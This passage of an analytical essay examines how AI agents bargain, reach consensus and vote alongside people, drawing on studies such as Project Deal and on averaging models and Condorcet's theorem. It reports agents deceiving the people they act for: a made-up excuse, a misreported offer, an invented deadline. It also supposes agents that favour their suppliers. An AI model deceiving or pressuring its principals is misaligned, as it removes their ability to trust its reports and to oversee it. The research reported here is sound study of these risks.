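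Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives her the higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

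A person who does what suits her best at the moment can therefore teach a robot poorly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulation, where a person steered a robot around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act on what it had learned. In one illustration, a demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot made better decisions after instructive demonstrations.

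Teaching worked best when the robot expected its teacher to be good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it could not tell apart the many sets of preferences that lead to the same perfect path.

The best solution to the game requires both players to follow a strategy worked out in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to do that. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that solves larger versions of the game and relaxes the assumption that the person acts rationally. In its solutions, the person still teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching, but this is a mathematical result, not an observation of people.

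The model also assumes that the person knows her own reward and that it stays the same, but the landlord may not know what he would accept until he sees an offer. A committee doesn't have a single θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as a possible extension. Finally, the model assumes that the robot has no interests apart from the person's, which the treasurer can't take for granted if an agent's supplier also bids for bridge work.

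### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the landlord's agent must accept or reject the £350,000 drains package. It predicts that the landlord would accept, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong decision would cost him £2,000. If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is 20% of £2,000, or £400. If it asks, the landlord loses £50 worth of time, and there is a 5% chance that he misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer. The expected loss from asking is therefore £50 plus 5% of £2,000, or £150, so the agent should ask.

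*CAPTURE* states the rule in general form for a choice between two options:

ask if e > κ + ε

Here e is the chance that the agent would be wrong without asking, κ is the cost of the question as a share of the cost of a mistake, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. In the example, κ is 50/2,000, or 2.5%, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 7.5%. If a mistake would cost only £200, κ rises to 25% and the threshold to 30%. The agent should then decide for itself, though it is no surer of what he wants. The rule assumes that the person errs equally often in both directions, and the paper offers no evidence of how accurate real answers are.

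A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", doesn't account for what is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had LLM-based agents decide whether to ask a question by weighing the expected benefit of the answer against the burden on the user. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the burden of questions was high.

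The arithmetic works only if the agent can judge its own chance of error. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates 2% will rarely ask. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish between how confident a system sounds and how well it can tell its correct judgements from its mistakes.

Several tasks may also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that when an agent searches longer for an answer on one task, the person is free to help with others, and that the agent can often do other work while it waits for a reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came. If the agent asks the landlord about the drains before any offers have arrived, he may not know what he would accept, and if it asks after the vote, his answer is useless. Even a well-timed question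 achieves little if he doesn't know enough to answer it.

### Theory of mind over a whole task

An agent could ask less if it were better at working out what people think. LLMs have had mixed results on written tests of this ability. In one test cited by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of the questions about mental states, but only about 50% of those that involved predicting behaviour and 15% of those that involved judging it. An agent with that weakness might know that the head teacher hasn't heard about the higher quote for the roof, yet still expect her to ask for the higher amount. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The tests are also limited. In a survey that Yin and colleagues cite, 75.5% of the measures covered only beliefs, not desires or intentions, and they usually relied on fixed stories about third parties.

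*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a longer interaction. Theory of mind is mutual when each side models the other and adjusts to what it infers. Yin and colleagues' doubts about giving AI systems a theory of mind are based on this experiment.

Each participant cooked burgers in a video game with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small LLM. The burgers shared ingredients, so a player who picked up bread gave little clue to which order she was filling. Everyone played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with an agent that lacked one. At intervals, the module reviewed the game so far and wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as starting with the most urgent order. The agent used this description to choose its actions and messages. Zhang and colleagues divided participants into four groups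 according to who could send messages, and analysed data from 68 people. The table gives the average of the participants' best scores.

| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to scores in any group. Yin and colleagues emphasise better understanding, and people felt that the agent with the module understood them better and, to a lesser extent, that they understood it better, but both effects were small. People judged the agent's understanding mainly by whether it did jobs that they weren't already doing.

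Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages, even though most people who could send them averaged fewer than one a game.

The experiment had only 16 to 18 people in each group, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the module. Zhang and colleagues also used only each person's best score, which left out the games in which a misunderstanding would have done the most damage. The module may not have worked as intended, either. In a trial with a fixed program as partner, the agent averaged 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. That gap could be due to chance, because each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely, though Zhang and colleagues call it a significant improvement.

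The task may also have required little inference from the module, because both players wanted the same result and could see everything the other did. An agent that bargains for an absent person has to infer much more.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had agents trade its employees' belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Sixty-nine volunteers from its San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. In an interview of less than ten minutes, Claude asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Once trading began, people could neither intervene nor be consulted by their agents.

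Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

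Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the markets and estimated that an agent using Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have been better at spotting good ones.

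Employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the rankings don't settle this. A 17 to 11 split could easily arise if people had no preference (p = 0.345), but it would also be expected if about 60% preferred Opus. People were comparing whole sets of purchases and sales, so the items may have mattered more to them than a few dollars' difference in price. The fairness averages could also hide an effect if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, because the ratings of an agent that did well in both roles would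 fall on opposite sides of the scale and still average about 4.

One employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his taste so accurately from so little information. But what he would want to buy depended on what he already had as well as on his taste. If the agent could have asked whether he already owned a snowboard, even a small chance of buying a duplicate would have justified the question.

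While arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, another agent made up a story about having been busy moving into a new home. A person who sends an agent to deal with colleagues may have to answer for what it tells them as well as what it buys.

Project Deal was a pilot that Anthropic ran with its own products and a self-selected group of its staff. Participants were trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. Many enjoyed the pilot, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But people did not bargain for themselves in any of the four markets, so the results can't show whether the agents made better deals than their principals would have. For the same reason, the price effects are evidence about agents dealing with agents.

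### How much the instructions matter

Some of the volunteers told their agents to bargain hard. They paid no less as buyers but got about $6 more per item as sellers. Almost all of that difference was associated with the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than instructions about style.

Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the opposite in *Agentic Interactions*. They had participants write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota, once as buyer and once as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were in effect dividing $4,000. Participants earned a bonus based on how much their agents secured, and they could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting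 them.

The participants all had the same goal, yet their agents' results varied widely. Personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, and the wording of the prompts, converted into numbers, explained about 63%. These percentages may overlap, because people's characteristics affect what they write. Switching models made little difference.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results varied at least as much when agents bargained for people as when people bargained directly, even though the agents had no information about their principals' characteristics. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk Imas gave about the experiment, men's and women's results differed in both settings, but in opposite directions. *Agentic Interactions* calls skill at getting an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

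Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two sets of findings. The instructions differed greatly between the two studies. In the car experiment, people wrote a full strategy, watched it play out and revised it. In Project Deal, they made some remarks in a short interview, and the analysis compared aggressive instructions with all the others. An asking price is also an instruction, so if the aggressive sellers asked for more because they were tougher, and not because they had better things to sell, their instructions did affect what they earned.

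An agent that knows exactly what each option is worth to its principal may still not bargain as he would. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, fixed the value of coloured chips for each player and compared trading in groups of three people with trading in groups of three LLM-based agents. In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the best-performing LLM agents about 62%. The agents that used GPT-4o reached a similar total by making more generous offers than people did, and the other agents accepted those offers more often. The landlord would care about this difference if his agent gave away more than he would. The study used models from 2024 and did not test groups that mixed people and agents.

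### Keeping the principal in touch

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can consult its principal while it bargains. They ran seven bargaining games with eight LLMs, 11,200 runs in total, and used another LLM to play the principal. An agent that bargained alone received a full description of the principal's preferences. An agent with a principal present had to ask about them, could consult the principal during the game and needed approval for the final deal.

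Agents earned 13.7% more on average when they could consult a principal. The gain was 7.0% when the principal participated fully only in an opening conversation, and there was no gain when the principal gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

The agents that bargained alone already had a full description of the principal's preferences, so better knowledge of those preferences does not explain these gains. The gains were largest in a game of haggling over one price (35.8%) and a game of splitting $100 (25.9%). Consultation made no significant difference in two other games, where the agents divided several kinds of goods and both sides could benefit by finding out who valued what. Across all the games, agents that consulted a principal made more aggressive opening offers on average. They seem to have earned more by pushing harder rather than by finding trades that suited both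 sides.

When the agents consulted their principals, they also misinformed them or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3% of the games. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another invented a two-minute deadline. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false claims and made-up urgency, roughly doubled with consultation. These problems persisted when the principal gave only stock replies, and they were not correlated with how much the agents earned.

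Pan and colleagues used an LLM both to play the principals and to identify the misconduct. Mirsky and colleagues warn that simulated partners can't replace evidence from people about trust or autonomy, and a real landlord might question a deadline that a simulated one accepted. But the simulated principals could not see the messages between the agents, and the landlord, who never comes to meetings, is in much the same position. Unless he can read the offers himself, an agent that consults him at every step could still lead him to approve a deal he would have turned down.

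## Consensus by gradual adjustment

If the committee settles its repair budget by gradual adjustment, participants move towards one another's proposals each round. Nobody has to explain a proposal, so participants seem to need little knowledge of one another's intentions.

### The averaging rule

A model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot describes this process. In each round, every participant moves to a weighted average of everyone's latest positions, including their own:

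x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is participant i's position in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to participant j. No weight is negative, and each participant's weights add up to 1.

Suppose the question is what share of the bridge repair to fund. The treasurer and the head teacher start at 0, and the maintenance agent stays at 1 throughout. Each of the two people gives the agent a weight of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 between herself and the other person. After one round they both stand at 0.2. Their distance from the agent shrinks by a fifth every round, so after t rounds they stand at 1 − 0.8^t, which is 0.49 after three rounds and about 0.89 after ten. If they gave the agent a weight of only 0.05, they would still get that far, but it would take 44 rounds.

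The calculation does not include the agent's reason for not moving. The agent may have an engineer's report that the others haven't seen, it may be favouring its supplier, or a fault may prevent it from revising its proposal. The two people end up at the same position whichever is true. If they knew the reason, they could change the weight they give the agent, but they would have to do so early. If they discover a fault after three rounds and cut the agent's weight to 0, they stay at 0.49, because each is averaging positions that the agent has already shifted. To undo its influence, they would have to go back to their starting positions, so there is good reason to write those down.

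Most participants do move a little. If everyone else gives an agent a weight of w, and the agent gives the others a combined weight of v, the final consensus is a weighted average of the starting positions in which the agent's share is w/(w + v), however large the group. With w at 0.2 and v at 0.4, the agent's share is a third. If v falls to 0.1, it rises to two-thirds. Two agents that never move from different positions can prevent consensus. If people give the first a weight of 0.2 and the second, which stays at 0, a weight of 0.1, they settle two-thirds of the way from the second agent's position to the first's.

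People do not literally compute averages, but in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019) describe the averaging model as a credible alternative to assuming that people in a network reason by Bayes' rule. They object, however, to the model's assumption that everyone starts with some information.

LLM-based agents sometimes reach consensus by averaging. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to agree on one. Without instructions on how to do this, the agents mostly moved to the average, and across 2,400 runs the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers. An agent told to be stubborn drew a compliant partner to its number, while two compliant agents could swap numbers indefinitely. Several stubborn agents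 could split a group of ten into two camps. The stubborn agents had much the same effect as the fixed agent in the calculation, though GPT-3.5 is an old model and no people took part.

### When the agreed answer is right

Unlike the question of how to split a budget, the question of how many more years the bridge will carry lorries has a correct answer. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when averaging finds such an answer. They assume that participants start with independent estimates whose errors tend to cancel out. As the group grows, everyone's opinion then converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential participant shrinks towards zero.

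Suppose each starting estimate is typically wrong by six years. If 100 participants have equal influence, they will agree on a figure that is typically wrong by about seven months. If one of them is an agent whose estimate counts for a third of the result, the typical error is at least two years, no matter how many people join.

A prominent group can cause the same problem even if none of its members stands out. Agents that run on the same model may also make correlated errors. Five agents that share an error and each have an influence of one-fifteenth do as much damage as one agent with an influence of one-third. Shared errors can distort votes similarly.

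Fast agreement does not indicate accuracy. If everyone copies the treasurer, the group agrees after one round, even if she is wrong. Hemmatian and colleagues report that, in research on people alone, seeing each other's answers narrowed the range of opinions, increased the group's error and made people overconfident. They also cite work in which networks that became denser over time outperformed fixed ones, because participants could explore independently before pooling their findings. To apply this, the committee would collect estimates of the bridge's life before anyone sees the maintenance agent's estimate.

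Averaging works without any knowledge of intentions, but it is very sensitive to errors in reading positions. In *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) consider participants who each see the others' opinions as slightly higher than they are. If everyone thinks the others want to keep a reserve £1,000 larger than they really do, and moves to the average of what she thinks they want, the proposals rise by £1,000 every round and never settle. Even one participant with a consistent bias can pull the group away from where it would otherwise have settled.

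Amir and colleagues propose a more robust rule. A participant who is within some tolerance ε of the others' average stays where she is, and one who is further away moves only to the edge of that range. In the bridge example, with the same weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the two people would stop at 0.5, where the average they calculate is 0.6. Under the ordinary rule, they would continue to 1. Amir and colleagues prove that, in certain large networks where each participant has a limited number of contacts, a participant who never moves can mislead only those within a limited distance. This result is of little use to a committee of five, because everyone is close to the agent.

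### Names and other conventions

Some choices have no halfway point. If some participants call a plan "the summer closure" and others call it "Option B", nobody can adopt an average of the two names. Under averaging, a lone holdout would eventually bring everyone to her position. Here she may have no effect, because a person who switches to a new name on her own will be at odds with almost everyone she talks to.

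Researchers study such conventions with the naming game, in which paired players each choose a name for something and succeed if the names match. A large enough committed minority that always uses its own name can overturn an established convention. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) gives the threshold as 25% of the group in experiments with people and 2% to 67% in populations of LLM-based agents, depending on the model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a threshold for seven. None of the seven thresholds fell between 21% and 25%, the range the paper uses for people. These figures come from groups of only people or only agents, so they don't show how many agents it would take to overturn a convention in a mixed group.

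Some groups of agents agree without adjusting because they start with the same habit. For five of the twelve models, the agents matched in all of their first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, when chance alone would have produced a match in one interaction in ten. A group can also develop a bias that none of its members has. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team that ran an earlier naming-game experiment, restates the team's finding that groups of agents favoured some names even when individual agents were initially unbiased. Checking the maintenance agent and the landlord's agent separately might therefore miss a preference that develops when they interact.

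### Three to eighteen agents in a group of 24

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how conventions form when people and LLM-based agents adjust to each other. Each group of 24 participants spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces. The shape could be seen as several different things. In every round, the software paired participants at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores, and the agents were instructed to collect as many points as possible. The people, recruited from universities in China, knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents, if any, were in their group.

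Chen and colleagues measured the strength of consensus as the average similarity between participants' sentences in the final round, where 1 means the sentences are equivalent.

| Agents | People | Strength of consensus | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | about 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | about 0.594 | −14.5% |
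| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

They describe three regimes: a few agents strengthened consensus, a larger number disrupted it, and it recovered when agents formed a large majority. Part of the drop may be due to the share of pairs that mixed a person with an agent. If people and agents each stuck to their own description, every mixed pair would disagree, and mixed pairs make up 23% of all pairs with three agents, 46% with eight, 52% with twelve and 39% with eighteen. Agreement would then be weakest with twelve agents, but it was weakest with eight.

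The experiment had 127 human participants in all, enough for only one group at each level. Chen and colleagues report highly significant differences between the first four groups, but their tests cannot show how much two groups with the same make-up would have differed. That matters because participants copy one another, so a catchy description in the third round could shape everything that follows.

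Chen and colleagues measured how far people and agents moved towards each other by comparing each participant's final sentence with the sentences the other side wrote in the first round. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further towards the people than the people did towards them (0.82 against 0.58), though with so few agents the difference could be due to chance. In the other three mixed groups, people moved significantly further towards the agents than the agents did towards them.

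The groups with three and eighteen agents agreed about equally strongly, but on different kinds of description. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with eighteen. An LLM rated how far each description compared the shape to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen. This LLM came from the same family as the agents, but two others found the same contrast. Chen and colleagues argue, from earlier research on conversation, that a label for the whole shape is more efficient to use than a list of its parts. If so, the group of eighteen agreed on a less efficient convention.

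Agents also had more than their share of influence on the final vocabulary. Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and checked who had used them in the first few rounds after they were first used. In the group where a third of the participants were agents, they put the agents' contribution at 60.7%. This score corrects for the numbers of people and agents, so 50% would mean that both had contributed equally per head. A score of 60.7% means that agents used the lasting words about one and a half times as often per head as people did, which is roughly 44% of those early uses.

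Ideas were slower to change. When Chen and colleagues grouped sentences by meaning and repeated the calculation, the agents' score in the same group was only about 36%, so the average person still contributed more to the lasting themes than the average agent. The score reached 100% with eighteen agents. A group may start to take its wording from agents while still getting most of its ideas from people.

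### Why people moved and the agents mostly didn't

Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than the people's, as expected of copies of the same model. Agents also borrowed less from their partners than people did in the first twenty rounds, and their habits shifted less between the first and second halves of the game. In terms of the averaging model, the agents started close together and had a low v, so they acted rather like a single participant that was slow to change and that everyone kept meeting.

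Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in three more groups, each with eight agents. In one, they instructed the agents to reuse their partners' phrasing. Agreement did not change significantly, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, fell by 43%. In another, they instructed the agents to keep their wording as stable as possible. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, and the agents' relative influence on ideas more than doubled.

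These instructions also changed the agents' goals, since the stubborn ones now aimed for consistency as well as points. Their partners could see only sentences that hardly changed. A person who took this for confidence about the shape would have been wrong and could not have found out from the game.

The third group used a smaller, less capable model from the same family. Consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents' relative influence on ideas fell by 23%. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent between rounds, so people had no stable target to move towards and converged more readily among themselves.

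LLM-based agents can be less steady than people. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of agents in a game where participants received feedback only about the group as a whole. The agents kept switching and overreacted to the feedback, so they coordinated differently from people even when they scored equally well. An agent's steadiness in one task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

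### Resistance and conformity

After the game, participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Across 495 answers from 55 people, they were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, after controlling for how similar the partner's description was to their own and to the group's average.

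This apparent resistance to AI may have arisen because people disliked a description first and then guessed that a machine wrote it. Someone who found "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" unhelpful, for example, might have attributed it to a machine for that reason. The ratings also measure what people said they would adopt, which may differ from what they adopted while playing for money.

In the group with eighteen agents, the gap reversed, and people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. That result is based on six people. Yet people in this group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents (p = 0.004). They also tended to think that AI had led the group to it, although this difference was not quite significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that people went along with expressions that had become central to the group without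 being persuaded of them.

They call the pull of the group's average "conformity pressure". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes the classic line-judgement experiments, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong, and distinguishes two possible reasons: treating the others' answers as evidence and wanting to avoid standing out. People in the tangram game also had a financial reason to conform. Each new partner came at random from the group, so the best way to earn a high score was to write what most participants were writing. In a group of eighteen agents and six people, a person who switched from "rabbit" to "triangle" may have been playing well without feeling any pressure. That would also explain how she could adopt a description and still disagree with it.

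Chen and colleagues infer that hiding which participants are AI would remove a useful form of resistance. That is plausible, and disclosure changes behaviour in cooperation games too, but their experiment can't confirm it because all the groups received the same notice. They also didn't vary what people knew about the agents' aims, so the results don't show whether an explanation such as "the agents want to match you" would have changed who moved towards whom. All the agents ran on one family of models, and they accept that the exact shares at which the regimes begin may depend on the model. A tangram is also a neutral subject, so the head teacher may give up "rabbit" more easily than her position on the school roof, in which she has a stake.

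### Bots that helped by making random moves

An older experiment with much simpler agents had a better result. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 sessions. In each session, 20 players were linked in a network and could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. Everyone had to pick green, orange or purple so that no two neighbours had the same colour. The group won or lost together, and the bonus, at most $3, fell to nothing over five minutes.

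Groups made up only of people often got stuck. Each player had chosen the best colour she could given her neighbours' colours, but a conflict remained somewhere in the network. To clear it, someone had to choose a worse colour for a while.

In some sessions, three bots replaced three people. A bot normally switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, but it picked at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition. The bots occupied the positions with the most links, those with the fewest, or random ones, which made nine conditions.

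Only one condition clearly improved on people alone. With 10% randomness and the most connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 games (85%), compared with 20 of 30 (67%) for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. The p-value was 0.015, or 0.005 after allowing for the difficulty of each network. A strict correction for nine comparisons requires a value below about 0.0056, which only the second figure meets, so the evidence is moderately strong.

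The bots' randomness spread to well-connected people, who took more chances, while people at the edge of the network took fewer. Even conflicts between people who had no links to a bot were resolved sooner. Bots that never chose at random left people stuck for longer, and bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. According to the supplementary information, groups with randomly placed bots that made no random moves solved only 45% of their games. That result could be due to chance, but those bots had the same purpose as the successful ones, so even a player who understood that purpose perfectly would not have known whether the bots would help.

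The bots were helpful, but the more randomly a bot behaved, the less satisfied its neighbours were with the behaviour around them. In a further experiment with 340 people, Shirado and Christakis labelled the bots on screen without explaining how they behaved. Solution times rose from 103 to 153 seconds. The difference was not significant, but with 20 games in each condition, a real slowdown remains possible. Players guessed differently at the bots' purposes. One concentrated on the people, suspecting that the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots resolve conflicts elsewhere.

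Shirado and Christakis also tried players that never changed colour. They worked out a valid colouring for the whole network and fixed three well-connected positions at their colours in that solution. Groups solved 18 of 20 of these games, about as many as with the best bots. In the averaging example, an agent that never moves pulls everyone to its position. Fixed players were useful here because the researchers had calculated the right colours in advance. Simulations showed that if the three colours had been fixed at random, 62% of the networks would have had no solution.

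Later studies extended this experiment but did not repeat it directly. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, simulated similar games without people and found that the benefit depended on how the random choices entered the agents' decisions and on the population. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used a game in which people could contribute to a common good. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. Bots that imitate people seem to help less. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

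### When nobody needs to know why

Players in the colouring game could ignore the bots' intentions because everyone wanted the same result and any valid colouring would do, of which some networks had thousands. No bot stood to gain from one solution over another, and its random moves had no intention behind them for people to misread. Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, suggested using the same approach to test different incentives for local and global coordination. That test would matter for groups of people and bots because a bot that favoured one colour could use its central position in the network to get that colour chosen.

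In the tangram game, everyone also earned money by matching, whichever description they settled on. But some descriptions suited people better than others, and people ended up agreeing less with the result as agents became the majority. Participants who share a goal can still have a stake in which option the group chooses. If a committee comes to use its agents' vocabulary, its members might say "Option B" for so long that the shopkeeper forgets it means closing the bridge all summer.

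When interests conflict, a participant can exploit people who assume its stated position is sincere. Suppose the others would spend £120,000 on the drains and the landlord's agent wants £200,000. The agent's starting position counts for a third of the result, as in the earlier example with w at 0.2 and v at 0.4. If it opens at £360,000 and then adjusts like everyone else, the group settles on £200,000. The agent appears to have given up £160,000, while the others have moved only £80,000. If they had known what it wanted and treated £200,000 as its opening position, the group would have settled on about £147,000.

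## Votes, vetoes and shared errors

If the committee votes on its repairs, the landlord's agent can no longer gain by opening with an inflated demand, as it could when members moved towards each other's positions. Its ballot counts once, however much it wants the drains repaired. A clerk can count the five ballots and announce the result without knowing why anyone voted as they did.

But only the clerk avoids this problem. The voters still have to decide how to vote, and anyone who relies on the result has to judge how much to trust a three-to-two majority.

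### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable majorities are. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. There is an odd number of voters, n, and each has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer. They choose independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

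P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. As long as p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40%, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

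Whether the bridge will carry lorries for another five years has a correct answer, but which two repairs the town should pay for may not. When the shopkeeper votes for the bridge because her customers cross it, she is expressing an interest. Her vote can't be correct or incorrect, so she has no probability p of being correct to put into the formula. Counting such votes may be worthwhile because it shows what most participants want, but adding voters would not make the result more likely to be correct.

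Participants can also vote for what benefits them, even on a question of fact. Suppose the maintenance agent's supplier wants the bridge contract, so the agent votes that the bridge is failing whatever its condition. The other four are each right 70% of the time. The group is then right 92% of the time if the bridge is failing, but only 65% if it is sound. Now suppose the landlord's agent wants the money for the drains and always votes that the bridge is sound. The two agents' votes cancel out, and the group is right 78% of the time, the same as the three people would be alone.

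A "failing" vote from someone who inspected the bridge looks the same as one from an agent whose supplier wants the repair work. A committee that cannot read intentions therefore doesn't know whether the theorem applies to its votes. It could compare each participant's past votes with what later turned out to be true, but few of a town's questions get a clear answer. It could also vote on the condition of the bridge first and choose the repairs afterwards, but then anyone who cares about the choice has a reason to vote dishonestly on the bridge's condition.

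### Voting for a second choice

Suppose each participant votes for one of the three pairs of repairs. The agenda lists the bridge and drains first, then the drains and roof, then the bridge and roof, and a tie goes to the pair listed earlier. Both agents vote for the bridge and drains. The treasurer and the shopkeeper vote for the bridge and roof. The head teacher most wants the drains and roof, which would leave £200,000 unspent, and least wants the bridge and drains. If she votes for her favourite, the other two pairs tie with two votes each, and the bridge and drains win because they are listed first. If she votes for the bridge and roof, that pair wins by three votes to two and the school gets its roof repaired.

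A better voting rule cannot remove this temptation entirely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one particular voter always decides, or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. The theorem doesn't show how often misreporting would help. In a majority vote between only two options, a voter can never do better than to back the one she prefers.

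To vote strategically, the head teacher has to predict the other ballots, which requires knowing what the other voters intend. The landlord's agent might be content with any pair that includes the drains. If it votes for the drains and roof, her honest vote would make her favourite tie with the bridge and roof, and her favourite would win the tie under the agenda. She would lose that win by voting for her second choice.

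Her ballot also misleads anyone who takes it at face value. An agent that learns what people want from their voting records would conclude that she cares more about the bridge than the drains.

### Four agents, one voice

Condorcet's theorem fails in another way when voters make correlated errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, which measures how much that share fluctuates from one question to the next:

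variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the voters' errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. An independent group with the same variance would have

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

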